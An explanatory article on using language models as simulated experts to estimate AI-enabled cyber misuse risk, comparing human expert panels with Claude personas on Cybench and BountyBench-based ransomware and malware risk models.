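# Language models as simulated experts for estimating AI risk from benchmark scores

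## What has to be estimated, and why a language model is asked

A quantitative risk model of AI misuse estimates the damage that people could do with help from an AI system, such as the yearly cost of ransomware once criminals have a capable one. These models need many numbers that nobody has measured, so researchers usually ask a panel of human specialists to estimate them. Since 2025, researchers have also prompted language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer as a specialist would. Much of this work concerns cyber attacks, for which SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has built nine risk models.

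### From test scores to harm

Developers and outside testers already measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score different systems. A cybersecurity benchmark may show that a system can find the flaw in a web login page. A regulator deciding whether the system is safe enough to release needs to know how much more damage attackers would do with it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capabilities as "only indicators of risk, not measures of risk". Its example is the safety document that OpenAI published with its o1 model, which lists many measurements of biological capability but doesn't translate them into real-world risk. Developers' safety frameworks have the same gap, since they attach safeguards to thresholds of capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling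 of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can tell how far a safeguard reduces risk until someone measures the risk itself.

A risk model fills the gap by breaking one route to harm into quantities, the risk factors, whose product is the expected yearly damage. The SaferAI models have four kinds of risk factor:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

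Take an invented case. Criminal gangs break into the networks of small firms, encrypt the files and demand a ransom. Suppose that 100 gangs do this, that each tries 20 firms a year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that a success costs the victim $200,000. That makes 2,000 attempts, 100 successes and $20 million of damage a year. If the gangs get no useful help from AI, these values are the baseline. Now suppose that every gang has an AI of some stated capability:

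| Risk factor | Baseline | With the AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 |
| Expected yearly damage | $20 million | $72 million | 3.6 |

The uplift is the change from the baseline, which is three percentage points for the chance of success. The damage more than triples even though none of the four factors doubles, because the factors are multiplied together. Errors multiply too, so an estimator who sets each factor a quarter too low gets less than a third of the true total.

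The formula also omits how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success, a limitation that Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Better odds ought to attract more attackers. SaferAI advises against using its exact figures for decisions at this stage. It publishes them so that critics can identify the particular number they dispute, which is hard to do with a verdict like "significantly higher risk".

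### The chance of success as a chain of steps

The third factor in the formula hides most of the detail. An attack succeeds only if the attacker gets through every necessary step, and SaferAI takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 objectives, such as gaining entry or acquiring administrator rights. Say that the invented gangs face four steps. Half of the attempts get into the network. Of those, 40% obtain administrator rights; of those, half reach the machines that matter; and of those, half manage to encrypt the files before someone stops them. The product is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, the 5% of the table. In general, for steps 1 to n:

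P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | steps 1 to n−1)

The upright bar means "given that", so each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The 40% applies to a gang that is already inside. An expert who gives a lower figure because most gangs never get inside has counted the difficulty of entry twice.

If the AI raises the chance of entry from 50% to 80% and changes nothing else, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 5% to 8%. Even certain entry would raise it only to 10%, because most attempts would still fail at one of the other three steps. Where attackers can try two independent ways into a network, with chances of 30% and 40%, the model puts the chance that at least one works at 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4, or 58%.

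How finely to divide the chain is a matter of judgment. Murray and colleagues, in the methodology paper, favour fairly narrow steps because they are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. They acknowledge that a written-out pathway omits some routes that an expert's overall hunch would have covered. They also acknowledge that experts may picture different mechanisms for the same narrow step, in which case the product of their answers corresponds to an attack that none of them had in mind. The cyber models also treat each step as either passed or failed.

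### Values that nobody can observe

The baseline has at least some evidence behind it. SaferAI drew on case studies, police and government reports and security firms' publications, mostly from before attackers used AI widely, and had specialists review the values. To test whether review catches errors, the methodology team falsified three of twelve probabilities and the reasons for them before sending the set to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is a weak test because it involved only one reviewer, but it does show that he was not approving figures without checking them.

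No such record exists for the values with AI. Few incident reports link a real loss to an AI system. Researchers can run experiments that compare people working with and without an AI, but these are expensive, and their results apply only to the model tested, which is soon out of date. Some of the questions also concern systems more capable than any that exist.

Modellers therefore infer the risk factor from a key risk indicator, a measurable sign such as a benchmark score. They describe the assumed AI by its capability level, the hardest benchmark task that it can solve. By Murray and colleagues' definition, the AI solves that task more than nine times out of ten, solves the easier ones too, and mostly fails on anything harder. A typical question is how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware if a given task is the hardest that its AI can solve. The experts assume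 that the group has full use of the AI, without safeguards, and they consider what else a system at that level could do. No formula converts the task into a probability, so someone has to estimate it by judgement.

### Two benchmarks as the measuring stick

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from four professional-level "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants must find and exploit a weakness in a prepared system to obtain a secret string, the flag. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), forensics, exploitation and a miscellaneous category. In one task, a login page requires a one-time password. The supplied files leak the user name and ordinary password, and a programming error lets the attacker skip the one-time password.

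Cybench measures a task's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They also predicted difficulty for AI. In the 2024 tests, most attempts at tasks with first solve times of up to 11 minutes succeeded, and no model solved a task above that without hints. Models have improved since then, and by late 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving more than half of the benchmark. First solve time is still a noisy measure. As Murray and colleagues note in the cyber report, a task can take long because it is tedious rather than difficult, and the fastest team is not typical.

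*BountyBench*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, is closer to real attacks. It uses 25 open-source software systems and 40 real vulnerabilities for which bug bounty programmes had paid between $10 and $30,485. An AI has to detect a vulnerability, exploit it or patch it. In one system, a platform for AI developers, any user could delete another user's project because the code never checked for permission.

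The BountyBench tasks have no first solve times, and the size of the bounty is a poor guide to difficulty. SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks in four different ways, merged the rankings, and compared the result with a cybersecurity expert's ranking of some of the tasks. The BountyBench scale therefore depends on a language model's judgment even before a language model simulates an expert.

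SaferAI chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark as capability levels. The top level represents saturation, meaning that an AI solves all or nearly all of the benchmark. Modellers use Cybench for risk factors that involve cryptography or the inventive use of tools, and BountyBench for those that depend on exploiting live systems. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the deception that many attacks start with, so the experts have to extrapolate from other kinds of tasks for those steps.

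### How a human panel supplies the numbers

In a Delphi study, experts make separate estimates, see one another's estimates and reasons, and then estimate again. SaferAI uses a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first studies the question alone and writes down four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. After a moderated discussion, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. The discussion is meant to bring out evidence and reveal questions that people have read differently, and the organisers do not press for consensus.

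Earlier research found that letting experts state their own confidence reduces overconfidence. But ranges given at different confidence levels have to be converted before anyone can compare them. Suppose an expert's best guess is 30%, with a plausible range of 20% to 45% and a confidence of 60%. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) converts every range to 80% confidence by stretching both sides in proportion, here by 80/60, which gives roughly 17% to 50%. SaferAI fits a probability distribution to the four numbers instead.

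Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people to predict future conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as starfish densities and water temperatures, and later compared the answers with the data. They were partly interested in calibration, which is how well people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. When people are well calibrated, 80% of the ranges they give with 80% confidence contain the true value. For the typical group, 69% of these ranges did so in the first round and 77% in the second. After discussion, six of the eight groups had more accurate best guesses than three quarters of the individuals. Years of experience and self-rated expertise did not predict who would do well.

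Some of the gain came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant first estimated 60 starfish per two-minute survey and corrected this to 0.6 during the discussion; the true figure was 0.14. Part of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question a second time, since the study had no comparison group that revised its answers without discussion. The support is even more indirect for AI misuse, because the reef data arrived within months, whereas nobody will soon observe how often gangs succeed with an AI that does not yet exist.

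### The cost, and the case for machine panels

The procedure is slow. SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small firms has ten risk factors, each estimated at five capability levels, so each expert makes 50 estimates per round and gives a range, a confidence level and a written reason for each. The team skipped steps whose baseline chance was already 85% or more, because an AI can add little there. Even so, one such risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cyber attacks. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed. They covered one of nine scenarios, and covering all nine would take thousands of estimates.

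Researchers have therefore turned to simulated experts, which are language models prompted to estimate as a described specialist would. The description, called a persona, covers the specialist's background and outlook. A machine panel is a group of simulated experts whose estimates are combined. SaferAI used five personas, including a "red team operator" who stages mock attacks on large companies. The experiment seemed worth trying because earlier research had found language models to be reasonable, though not fully accurate, forecasters of public events.

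Language models have advantages besides speed. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) point out in *Scalable Delphi* that researchers can rerun a panel of models when new evidence arrives or an assumption changes, and can withhold a piece of information to see how much the estimates depended on it. Human experts can't forget a document they have already read, so the same panel can't repeat its estimates without it.

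The answers may still be wrong. Averaging helps a human panel because its members err in different directions, but five personas played by one language model may well all err in the same direction. It therefore matters whether machine estimates track human judgment where both exist. It also matters whether they repeat the biases of the people whose writing the models learned from, because agreement with human experts would then be weak evidence of accuracy. A machine panel will also give an interval for any question, even one with almost no evidence, so its stated uncertainty may be narrower than the evidence supports (false precision).

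## A human panel maps Cybench tasks to malware development

To test whether language models' estimates track human judgment, researchers need human estimates of the same quantity. Murray and colleagues collected an early set in a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, published in March 2025. Cybersecurity specialists estimated how likely a criminal group is to succeed at one step of an attack when it has an AI of a stated capability. People made all the estimates, and a language model only helped write the briefing material.

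### One risk factor and five tasks

In the pilot's scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company in the S&P 500. The group gets into the company's systems, installs malware, spreads through the network and acquires administrator rights. It then steals data or money, or demands a ransom. The pilot covers only one of the full risk model's six factors, the chance that the group develops and deploys working malware. The team chose this factor because writing malware is close to ordinary programming, for which several benchmarks exist.

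The organisers asked the experts to assume that the phishing had already worked and that the group had full use of the AI. They gave the experts a baseline of 25% for a group without AI, an estimate from professional forecasters in a separate study.

Five Cybench tasks served as the capability levels:

| Task | First solve time | What the solver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | Find two hidden pieces of the flag in a malicious script that opens a back door |
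| Network Tools | 42 min | Overflow a fixed-size block of memory to take control of a program |
| Unbreakable | 2 h 3 min | Make a Python program run a command although it rejects many characters and words |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 h 4 min | Escape a restricted environment through the way Python unpacks stored data |
| Frog WAF | 5 h 30 min | Get past a web application's firewall and run commands on the server |

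The team wanted tasks that resemble an attacker's work, relate to malware and cover the range of difficulty. The easiest task they chose doesn't much resemble an attacker's work, since it's a forensics exercise in reading somebody else's malware. Four Cybench tasks have longer solve times than Frog WAF, but the team considered the hardest tasks less relevant to malware. Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped draft the task descriptions that the experts read, and one of Cybench's creators reviewed them.

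### A two-hour workshop

The organisers invited twenty specialists in AI and cybersecurity. Eleven accepted and nine came, from bodies that included the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Cisco. One participant, Pierre-François Gimenez, is also an author of the paper. The organisers divided them into two panels, A and B, because larger groups tend to overlook some members' opinions. They separated colleagues from the same organisation and gave each panel members from both the public and private sectors.

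The workshop took place online and followed a compressed version of the IDEA procedure. For each task, participants had seven and a half minutes to read the description and enter a percentage with a short reason. They then saw the other estimates in their own panel and discussed them for five minutes, after which they had two and a half minutes to enter a final percentage. The two panels never discussed the tasks with each other.

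Each participant gave a single number, without the plausible range that SaferAI's later procedure requires. The pilot's estimates can therefore be compared with a machine panel's best guesses, but they can't be used to check whether a machine's stated uncertainty is narrower than a human expert's.

Two people left after the first hour, and the organisers discarded the answers of two others who had misread the question. The published data cover the remaining seven people, only five of whom answered for all five tasks.

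### The estimates

The table gives every estimate in percent, before and after discussion. The averages and gaps follow from the individual answers.

| Expert | It Has Begun | Network Tools | Unbreakable | Just Another Pickle Jail | Frog WAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: expert 1 | 30 → 28 | 55 → 45 | 40 → 40 | 55 → 60 | 65 → 70 |
| A: expert 2 | 28 → 29 | 40 → 41 | – | – | – |
| A: expert 3 | 35 → 28 | 35 → 35 | 30 → 32 | 40 → 55 | 70 → 70 |
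| A: expert 4 | 27 → 28 | 42 → 45 | 50 → 45 | 60 → 60 | 75 → 75 |
| **Panel A average** | 30.0 → 28.3 | 43.0 → 41.5 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 51.7 → 58.3 | 70.0 → 71.7 |
| B: expert 5 | 25 → 25.5 | 27 → 27 | 30 → 30 | 35 → 33 | 37 → 38 |
| B: expert 6 | 75 → 30 | 25.1 → 28 | – | – | – |
| B: expert 7 | 25.5 → 25.5 | 30 → 28 | 30 → 30 | 32 → 33 | 38 → 38 |
| **Panel B average** | 41.8 → 27.0 | 27.4 → 27.7 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 33.5 → 33.0 | 37.5 → 38.0 |
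| **Gap after discussion** | 1.3 | 13.8 | 9.0 | 25.3 | 33.7 |

Both panels' estimates started close to the 25% baseline. Panel A's then rose to about 72%, while panel B's reached only 38%. If nothing else in the risk model changes, an AI that can solve Frog WAF would multiply expected damage by about 2.9 using panel A's estimates and about 1.5 using panel B's.

Expert 6's first answer is the oddest entry. It fell from 75% to 30% within minutes, and the expert gave no written reason. A drop that large looks more like a misunderstanding that the discussion cleared up than a change of mind about AI.

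Discussion brought the answers within a panel closer together. On Just Another Pickle Jail, panel A's answers ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% after. The gap between the panels barely changed, averaging 17.6 percentage points before discussion and 16.6 after. Lorenz and Fritz, who later reran the study with panels of language models, report the 16.6 figure. A joint discussion might have narrowed the gap, but nobody tried one. The two identical answers of 38% for Frog WAF mean little, because the two people who gave them had by then been talking to each other for most of the workshop.

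Murray and colleagues summarise the results in two ranges. The group's chance of success rises from 25% to 30–35% with the AI systems of early 2025, and to 40–65% with an AI that saturates Cybench. The second range describes the experts' answers poorly. Their final estimates for Frog WAF were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, none of which falls inside it. The average is 58%, 12 points from the nearest individual answer. The paper also plots the two panels separately, and that plot represents the data better than the combined figure.

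The range for existing systems is also out of date, because newer AIs solve far more of Cybench. As AI systems improve, the relevant tasks become the harder ones, on which the panels disagreed most.

### Why the panels disagreed

Panel A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so an AI that solves difficult technical problems would supply much of the skill they lack. The panel also thought the harder tasks more closely resembled real malware development. Expert 1 pointed out that in Frog WAF the attacker can't see the source code and has to deal with several programming languages at once. Expert 4 had seen fairly good attackers go to some trouble to avoid web application firewalls.

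Panel B saw a capture-the-flag task as an isolated puzzle. Real malware development involves many connected problems, and an AI that solves one may find the rest just as hard. The panel added that few people know how to build an effective attack tool around a language model. Expert 5 admitted they could not solve Just Another Pickle Jail within four hours, but put the group's chance at only 33%. On the next task, the same expert wrote that the discussion had shifted attention from the task's difficulty to how well it represented a real network.

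The panels therefore interpreted a solved task differently. Panel A took it as a sign of broad ability that would carry over to other parts of the job, but panel B doubted that it would. A higher score on the same kind of task can't settle this disagreement, so Murray and colleagues argue that building more capture-the-flag tasks won't help. They call the distance between a test result and its real-world meaning the inference gap. To reduce it, they mainly suggest testing more directly, for example with uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI with people who don't.

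Two of the participants, Lukošiūtė and Swanda, had raised a related doubt a month earlier in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025). They observe that language models write convincing phishing emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing between 2022 and 2023. The difficulty of writing the emails had probably not been limiting attackers, though they allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools. Both worked at Cisco, so the rule about colleagues should have put one of them in each panel.

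Participants disagreed partly because the question left details open. They asked how strong the company's defences were, how well the average group could use an AI, and how long the group had to finish the malware. They also asked whether the AI could solve the task every time or had solved it only once, and whether it needed several attempts. The organisers noticed that people were answering on different assumptions. Even within panel A, the shared argument was about groups with limited skills, while expert 4's notes describe attackers who can already find and exploit a chain of weaknesses, but not automatically. An AI that solves Network Tools would help one of these groups much more than the other.

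### Unbreakable and the trouble with solve times

Unbreakable uses a Python function that runs any text it receives as code. As a safeguard, the program rejects digits, spaces, quotation marks, most brackets and words such as "import", so the solver has to write a working command without any of these. The first human team to solve it needed 2 hours and 3 minutes, almost three times as long as for Network Tools.

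Panel A nevertheless lowered its average from 41.5% to 39%. The three experts who stayed had averaged 41.7% on Network Tools, so expert 2's departure doesn't explain the drop. Expert 1 thought the task was tedious rather than creative and noted that much has already been written about this kind of trick. Expert 4 worried that the solve time was a misleading measure of difficulty. In panel B, expert 5 didn't find the task much harder than the previous one, and the panel's average rose by only two points.

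The original Cybench tests give a little support to the experts' suspicion. None of the AIs solved a task with a time above 11 minutes unaided. When Zhang and colleagues divided the tasks into guided steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one with a time of 2 hours and 3 minutes, which is also Unbreakable's time. But the guided steps give away part of the solution, so this is weak evidence.

The experts could discount the solve time because they had the task description and knew the techniques involved. An estimator that did not discount it would have raised its estimate more.

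### How wide a target the pilot sets

Murray and colleagues acknowledge the pilot's weaknesses. The sample was small even for a Delphi study, and participants had only fifteen minutes per task, which left little time to think. The tasks always came in order of increasing solve time, and some participants felt drawn to raise their answer each time. The results also cover only one step of one scenario and are based on Cybench alone, whereas SaferAI's later study with nine experts also used BountyBench.

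Murray and colleagues suggest treating panel B's figures as a cautious lower bound on the uplift. That seems too strong, because the figures are only the lower of two opinions, and the pilot gives no reason to think the true uplift can't be lower still. No outcome data exist to show which panel was closer.

A machine panel that comes within 16.6 points of a human panel therefore agrees with it as well as the other human panel did, on average. This is an easy standard to meet, even without any knowledge of cybersecurity. A rule that ignores the tasks' content and assigns them 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%, from easiest to hardest, differs from panel A's final averages by 8.9 points on average, and from panel B's by the same amount. It is closer to both panels than they are to each other.

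The average also hides how much the target varies between tasks. On It Has Begun, the panels were about one point apart, but both had barely moved from the baseline, so a machine panel could match them by repeating the 25% it was given. On Frog WAF, the panels averaged 38% and 72%. A machine estimate near 70% would be close to panel A's, but that would not be evidence that panel A was right.

Getting the order of the tasks right isn't much of an achievement either, because the order follows from the solve times and the human experts may have raised their answers partly from habit. The Unbreakable task is a more useful test, because it's the only one where a panel lowered its average even though the solve time had gone up.

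## Simulated and human experts compared on one ransomware model

The pilot covered a single risk factor and didn't collect ranges. For their later cyber report, Murray and colleagues had nine specialists estimate a complete risk model, with ranges, and had five simulated experts estimate the same model. None of SaferAI's other eight risk models has estimates from both kinds of panel, so the comparison covers only one kind of attack.

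### The scenario and the two panels

In the scenario, a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources attacks firms of 75 to 250 employees. It gets in through a flaw in an application the firm has put online, copies the firm's data, encrypts the files and demands a ransom averaging about $100,000. Six of the ten risk factors are probabilities: that the gang gets in, runs its code, acquires administrator rights, spreads through the network, does the damage and gets paid. The others are quantities, such as the number of gangs, the number of attempts each makes per year and the size of the ransom.

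SaferAI calls its nine human experts a convenience sample. They made estimates twice, with an online workshop in between. The five simulated experts were one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering under different personas. They gave only one round of estimates, because a second round had made little difference in early trials.

### Close on probabilities, lower on quantities

The machine panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Murray and colleagues don't say whether these are relative differences or percentage points. If the human estimate is 30%, a relative difference of 6% puts the machine's at about 28% or 32%, while a difference of six points puts it at 24% or 36%. Either way, the machine panel was closer to the humans than the pilot's two human panels were to each other, which differed by 16.6 points on average. This comparison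 is rough because the two studies asked about different things.

Two estimates can also be close even when the uplift they imply differs widely. Suppose the baseline is 50%, and the human experts estimate 56% with the AI while the simulated experts estimate 53%. The simulated estimate is about 5% lower than the human one, but its uplift is half as large, at 3 percentage points instead of 6. Both panels also knew the baselines, so repeating those might come close to the human estimates too, as it would have on the pilot's easiest task.

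The human and simulated panels disagreed much more about quantities. The simulated panel's estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. If the humans expected 1,000 attempts, for example, the simulated panel might expect as few as 300.

The human experts also disagreed about quantities, for reasons that came out in the workshop discussion. On the number of gangs, some thought technical skill wasn't the main barrier. Many ransomware attackers are affiliates who use an established group's tools and name, and joining can require a reputation and a deposit, which an AI can't supply. One such group, LockBit, asked newcomers for one bitcoin. Other experts expected new gangs to use old, freely available ransomware code instead of becoming affiliates. On the number of attempts, some stressed that an AI could automate the slow technical work of finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. Others doubted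 that gangs would want to attack much more often, because more attacks would draw attention.

Across all nine risk models, the simulated experts give reasons that resemble those on the sceptical side of this discussion. They cite the risk of police detection and a lack of infrastructure as limits on the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues also say that the machine estimates resemble those of the more conservative human experts.

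A machine panel's estimate can therefore be far below the human average and still match most of the human estimates. Suppose eight experts expect 250 gangs once the gangs have AI, and a ninth expects 2,000. The human average is 444. A machine estimate of 250 would be 44% below that average, even though it matches eight of the nine experts.

Murray and colleagues say that the simulated experts may systematically underestimate total risk. This would follow if the human experts' average were closer to the truth, but there are no data on real attacks to check that against.

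As evidence that the method works, the cyber report cites a separate 2025 SaferAI post by Quarks, Tlaie Boria and colleagues, *LLM-simulated expert judgement for quantitative AI risk estimation*. The post's link doesn't open, and web searches found no copy. The cyber report gives little detail about the post's experiments beyond the finding that the simulated experts resembled the more conservative human experts. It describes the findings as initial and in need of further validation.

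### How small gaps become a tenfold difference

The human panel's estimates imply a much larger increase in total risk than the machine panel's, in places more than ten times as large. The two panels' probabilities agree closely, but the model multiplies its factors, so differences between the panels' estimates compound.

If the human estimate is 6% higher than the machine's, in relative terms, at each of five steps, the estimated chance that the whole attack succeeds is 1.06⁵, or 1.34, times as high. Across all six of the ransomware model's probabilities, the ratio would be 1.42. If the 6% means percentage points, the effect can be larger. For example, a human estimate of 56% and a machine estimate of 50% at each of five steps give a ratio of 1.76.

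Differences in the quantities multiply on top of this. The following figures are invented, but they are well within the reported gaps, since a machine estimate that is half the human one is only 50% lower:

| Risk factor | Human estimate divided by machine estimate |
|---|---|
| Chance of success (five steps, each 6% higher) | 1.34 |
| Number of attackers | 2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 2 |
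| Damage per successful attack | 2 |
| **Expected yearly damage** | **10.7** |

The calculation assumes the gaps are all in the same direction. If the machine's probabilities were too high at some steps and too low at others, the errors would partly cancel. An average gap of 6% doesn't show which happened. The machine's estimates of quantities were often lower, so there is less reason to expect those errors to cancel.

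The way SaferAI combines the experts' estimates also affects the total. Its simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every risk factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. An expert who gives high values for several factors therefore has a very large effect. Suppose eight experts expect no change from AI, while a ninth expects it to triple the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage. The ninth expert's total is 27 times the baseline, which raises the panel's average to 3.9 times the baseline.

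The published results suggest that a few large estimates may have raised the human panel's average total. That average lies above the middle half of the panel's simulated values, so at least three quarters of those values are below it. The gap between the panels would probably be smaller if it were measured with medians. The average is still a reasonable measure, because expected damage should include rare and very costly outcomes. But the tenfold difference doesn't show that a typical human expert expected ten times as much damage as the language model estimated.

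Part of the comparison also uses different tasks. The human experts worked with five tasks from each benchmark and the machine panel with ten. To represent the AI systems of late 2025, SaferAI used the human estimates for a Cybench task with a first solve time of 11 minutes and the machine estimates for one with a time of 43 minutes. The machine estimates were therefore for a somewhat more capable AI on Cybench but still showed a smaller increase in damage, so this mismatch is unlikely to have caused the gap. At saturation, both panels gave estimates for the same tasks.

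It would help to ask both panels for the total directly. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online post about this approach, suggests asking specialists for the yearly risk and expects this to give better estimates than a risk model. Even if the commenter is wrong, one could compare each panel's direct answer with the product of its separate estimates. If the two panels' direct answers were close, most of the tenfold gap would come from multiplying the separate estimates rather than from a real disagreement about ransomware.

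### Lower estimates for harder tasks

The human panel's estimate of total risk rose steadily as the assumed AI solved harder tasks. The simulated panel's estimate did not always rise, and for some risk factors the simulated experts gave a lower estimate for an AI that solved a harder task than for one that solved an easier task.

This is a logical error. According to the prompt, the AI can solve the stated task and every easier one, so a gang with the more capable AI has everything the other gang has and more. The estimate should stay the same if the harder task adds nothing useful, but it shouldn't fall.

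Murray and colleagues offer three explanations. The language model may have responded to how relevant each task is to the step of the attack, rather than to the AI's whole range of abilities. It may have judged the tasks' difficulty more accurately than SaferAI's ranking. Or the human experts' answers may have risen steadily partly because they saw all the task descriptions together and felt that their answers ought to go up.

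Human experts noticed the same problem, which gives some support to the explanation based on relevance. When they discussed how the gang gets in, they pointed out that a BountyBench task about Gunicorn, a program that runs websites, was closer to this step than some of the harder tasks and so might give more uplift. Krys, one of the cyber report's co-authors, says experts have sometimes found the task they were given largely irrelevant to the step they had to estimate. The humans apparently allowed for this without lowering their total as the tasks got harder.

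The ranking may also be wrong, because the pilot experts doubted Unbreakable's solve time and a language model helped rank the BountyBench tasks. A wrong ranking would explain why the simulated expert treated a supposedly harder task as easy, but it wouldn't justify a lower estimate, because the AI described in the prompt can still solve all the earlier tasks.

These explanations predict different patterns, so researchers could test them:

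- If relevance is the cause, the same two tasks should reverse at some steps of the attack and not at others. Specialists who haven't seen the estimates could rate how relevant each task is to each step, and the reversals should occur where the harder task has the lower rating.
- If the ranking is wrong, the same two tasks should tend to reverse at every step. Sorting the tasks by how often AI systems actually solve them should remove most of the reversals.
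- If the humans' steady rise comes from seeing the tasks together, experts who see one task at a time, in random order, should produce reversals too. A language model that estimates all the levels in one answer should produce fewer.

Chance is another possible explanation. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and neighbouring tasks in the machine panel's longer list are close in difficulty, so a small random difference could easily put them in the wrong order. Shuffled AES and EzMaze, for instance, are 34th and 35th of 42 Cybench tasks by solve time. Running each prompt several times would test this, because random reversals would change from run to run.

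SaferAI could also force the estimates to rise by correcting any that fall. This would make the results look more sensible, but it would hide the evidence that the language model hadn't fully followed the question.

### Agreement, or five copies of one opinion

The simulated experts disagreed less with one another than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues measure this by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by their average. Because this measure adjusts for the size of the estimates, the simulated experts' lower estimates of quantities don't by themselves explain the smaller spread.

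The smaller spread could reflect genuine agreement, or mistakes that all five personas share because they come from one language model. Murray and colleagues suggest that the personas may be too similar.

To see why the difference matters, suppose two panels each have five experts, and each expert typically misses the true value by ten percentage points. The errors are independent in one panel and have a correlation of 0.8 in the other, so the second panel's experts mostly err in the same direction.

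| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of one expert | 10 points | 10 points |
| Typical spread within the panel | 10 points | 4.5 points |
| Typical error of the panel's average | 4.5 points | 9.2 points |

The second panel appears to agree more, but its average is about twice as far from the truth as the first panel's and hardly more accurate than a single expert. Judging the panels' accuracy by their spread would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

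The human panel isn't fully independent either, since its members talked to each other between rounds and read much of the same material, but they kept disagreeing for reasons they could explain. Their estimates of how the gang spreads through a network varied widely, partly because it can do so in more than one way. An AI could help even unskilled attackers deceive employees, but it would have to be quite strong to help them exploit technical flaws. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at programming would be good at negotiating a ransom. One argument was that newer training methods can produce systems that are excellent at technical work but not much better at writing. A panel whose estimates vary little on such questions may have overlooked a reason to be uncertain.

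A second round brought no improvement, which fits the idea that the personas are similar. A second round helps in most human Delphi studies, but five personas of one model may have little new information to exchange. This is weak evidence, however, because experts who already agreed for good reasons wouldn't change their answers much either.

A direct check would be to run a single persona five times and compare the spread with that of the five personas. If the spreads were about the same, the personas would add only random variation. Another check is to use language models from several developers, as Lorenz and Fritz did in their rerun of the pilot. Different models may still share errors learned from the same texts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent specialists.

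### Consistency, and the human lapses

An expert who disagrees with the others should usually be less certain, unless they know something the others don't. Murray and colleagues test for this by comparing the width of each expert's plausible range with the distance between that expert's best guess and the group's average. They calculate a rank correlation, which would be 1 if an expert's ranges always widened as their best guesses moved further from the average, and 0 if the two were unrelated.

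The human experts' scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts adjusted the width of their ranges in much the way the test is designed to detect, while for others the width was almost unrelated to how far their estimates were from their colleagues'. The simulated experts were, on average, even less consistent for both probabilities and quantities.

This score doesn't measure calibration, which would require the true values. All nine humans could be close together and wrong, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. An expert with good private reasons for an unusual view would also score badly for giving a narrow range far from the average. The machine panel's low score may partly result from how similar its five best guesses are. When guesses are almost the same, their distances from the average are tiny and mostly accidental, so the widths of the ranges are unlikely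 to track them closely.

Some individual human answers were also odd. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave an estimate only a third as large. One expert gave the same answer for all five tasks on one risk factor, although the others generally expected more uplift from harder tasks.

The repeated answer may not be a mistake. Several experts argued that ransom payments depend on company policy and on what the victim can afford, and an expert who believes this could reasonably expect no extra uplift from a better AI. The answer below the baseline is harder to defend. Still, nine experts giving 50 best guesses each would produce 450 per round, so two odd cases don't show that the panel was careless. They are evidence, though, that a gap between the language model's estimate and an individual expert's isn't always due to an error by the language model.

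### Heavy tails and narrow ranges

The two panels also differed in how much weight they gave to extreme outcomes. To compare the shapes of distributions on different scales, Murray and colleagues subtracted the median from each total risk value and divided by the width of the middle half of the distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, some values lie many of these widths from the median.

The tails of the human panel's estimates grew heavier from the baseline to the AI systems of late 2025, and heavier again at saturation, as one would expect from people estimating the effects of abilities that nobody has yet observed. The machine panel's uncertainty, by contrast, was similar at all three levels, though lowest for existing AI.

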